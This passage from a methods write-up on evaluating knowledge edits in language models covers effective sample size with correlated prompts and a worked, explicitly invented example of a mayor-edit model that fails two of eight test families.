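Suppose a model is right 99% of the time in each of eight independent families. It would pass the whole test less than 1% of the time with 59 trials per family, and 74% of the time with 181 trials per family.

These figures assume independent answers, but prompts about the same edit tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers about one edit. With *k* edits and *m* prompts for each, the answers carry as much information as

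$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 200 edits, five prompts each and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 3, so 1,000 answers are worth about 333. At a success rate of 97%, the ordinary 95% margin of error grows from 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points.

Writing more prompts for the same edits soon stops helping. However large *m* becomes, *n*_eff can't exceed *k*/ρ, which is 400 here. Doubling the number of edits instead would raise it to 667. Testers can estimate ρ from the results. If *p* is the success rate and *r* is the share of same-edit pairs in which both answers are right, then

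$$\rho=\frac{r-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

For example, *p* = 0.90 and *r* = 0.855 give ρ = 0.5.

A comparison between two methods needs enough questions on which they differ. In one of Singh's experiments, the methods differed on only four of 63 questions, and the same method got all four right, giving it a 6.4-point lead. If the two methods were equally good, all four questions would still favour the same method with probability 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%.

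A high success rate across all edits also doesn't guarantee that each edit works. If 95% of a model's answers about the mayors of 200 towns are right, it could still name the wrong mayor for ten towns every time. Testers should list the edits that fail repeatedly, and set a separate minimum success rate for any fact that is too important to get wrong.

### An invented model goes through the test

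The results in this example are invented. The service tests its edited model with 200 edits and five prompts per edit in each family. Assuming ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 answers in each family are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, so a family has to score about 93% to certify 90%. The lower bounds use the Wilson method, a standard formula for the confidence interval of a proportion. In the last two families, the testers kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly. All figures are percentages.

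| Family | Edited model | Lower bound | Unedited | Unedited, fact in prompt | Known facts, before → after editing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and close rewordings | 97 | 95.0 | 2 | 99 | 98 → 98 | Pass |
| Residents' own words | 96 | 93.8 | 3 | 99 | 98 → 97 | Pass |
| Related text first | 95 | 92.6 | 1 | 97 | 96 → 96 | Pass |
| Checking a claim | 96 | 93.8 | 5 | 98 | 97 → 97 | Pass |
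| Two steps | 78 | 74.0 | 2 | 89 | 88 → 88 | Fail |
| Longer task | 95 | 92.6 | 2 | 97 | 96 → 95 | Pass |
| Same town, other facts | 72 | 67.8 | 100 | 95 | n/a | Fail |
| Other towns | 97 | 95.0 | 100 | 99 | n/a | Pass |

The service rejects the model because two families fail. The model would have passed if the service had checked only the average of the eight scores, which is 90.8%, just above the minimum. A conventional evaluation might have tested only the template, rewordings and other towns, and the model scores 96% or 97% on each of those.

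The edited model fails on other facts about the same town because the edit over-generalises, evidently tying the new mayor's name too closely to the town's name. Of the 280 wrong answers in that family, 231 name the new mayor, for example as the mayor in 2019 or as the chief of police. The fact itself causes little confusion, since the unedited model scores 95% with the new fact in its prompt. General damage is also unlikely, because the edited model still answers well about other towns.

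The two-step failure has two causes. On known facts, accuracy falls from 98% on the template to 88% on two-step questions, so the model finds this format hard even without an edit. On edited facts, it falls from 97% to 78%. The extra loss is

$$(97-78)-(98-88)=9\text{ points}$$

with a margin of error of about six points. This part is under-generalisation caused by the edit. The other ten points reflect the format.

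A better editing method could recover the nine points, but the score would then be about 87%, still below the minimum. To pass this family, the service must also use a more capable model or let the current one write out its reasoning.

The controls also suggest a simpler solution, which is to leave the model unedited and put the new fact in its prompt. The model would then pass every family except the two-step questions. The service presumably has a list of current mayors, so it could look up the right one and add the name to each prompt. It would also have to test the lookup, because the control's prompt always contains the right fact.

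### Objections to the design

Such a test requires many answers. The invented one needs 36,000: 8,000 from each of the edited, unedited and prompted models, plus 12,000 about known facts. Each answer must also be judged, and Gu and colleagues say that judge models require a lot of computation. The service could cut the total to 7,200 by writing one prompt per edit in each family. That would leave 200 independent answers per family and raise the score needed to pass only from about 93% to about 94%, but it would reveal less about which edits fail repeatedly. The service can reuse the unedited model's answers when it tries another editing method. It can also start with the families most likely to fail and stop at the first failure, unless it wants a full diagnosis.

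Some prompts have no agreed answer. For instance, whether a new mayor also heads the local police board may depend on a regional law that the test writers don't know. A sensible approach is for two people to write down the right answers separately before any model runs, then drop the prompts on which they still disagree after checking the facts. They should report how many they dropped, since the most distant consequences of an edit are also the most open to dispute.

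If the statement of intended use is narrow, the test needs few families in which the target is right. For example, a program that fills in forms might always send the model the same sentence, and an edit for that program needn't work when the model is asked for a letter. The test still needs families in which the target is wrong if the model does any other work. Acceptance covers only the stated use, so a chat assistant built on the same edited model would need a new test.

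Developers can tune their methods to public prompts such as those in zsRE and CounterFact, and a sealed family loses much of its value once the editing team has read it. Even a list of which families failed lets the team target them. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. An unfit model with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The service should therefore set a limit on attempts in advance and write new prompts for each one. To check whether an old family is still valid, it can write a new one for the same kind of departure and test the same edited model on both. If the model scores 96% on the old prompts and 80% on equally difficult new ones, the old family no longer measures how well the model handles that departure.
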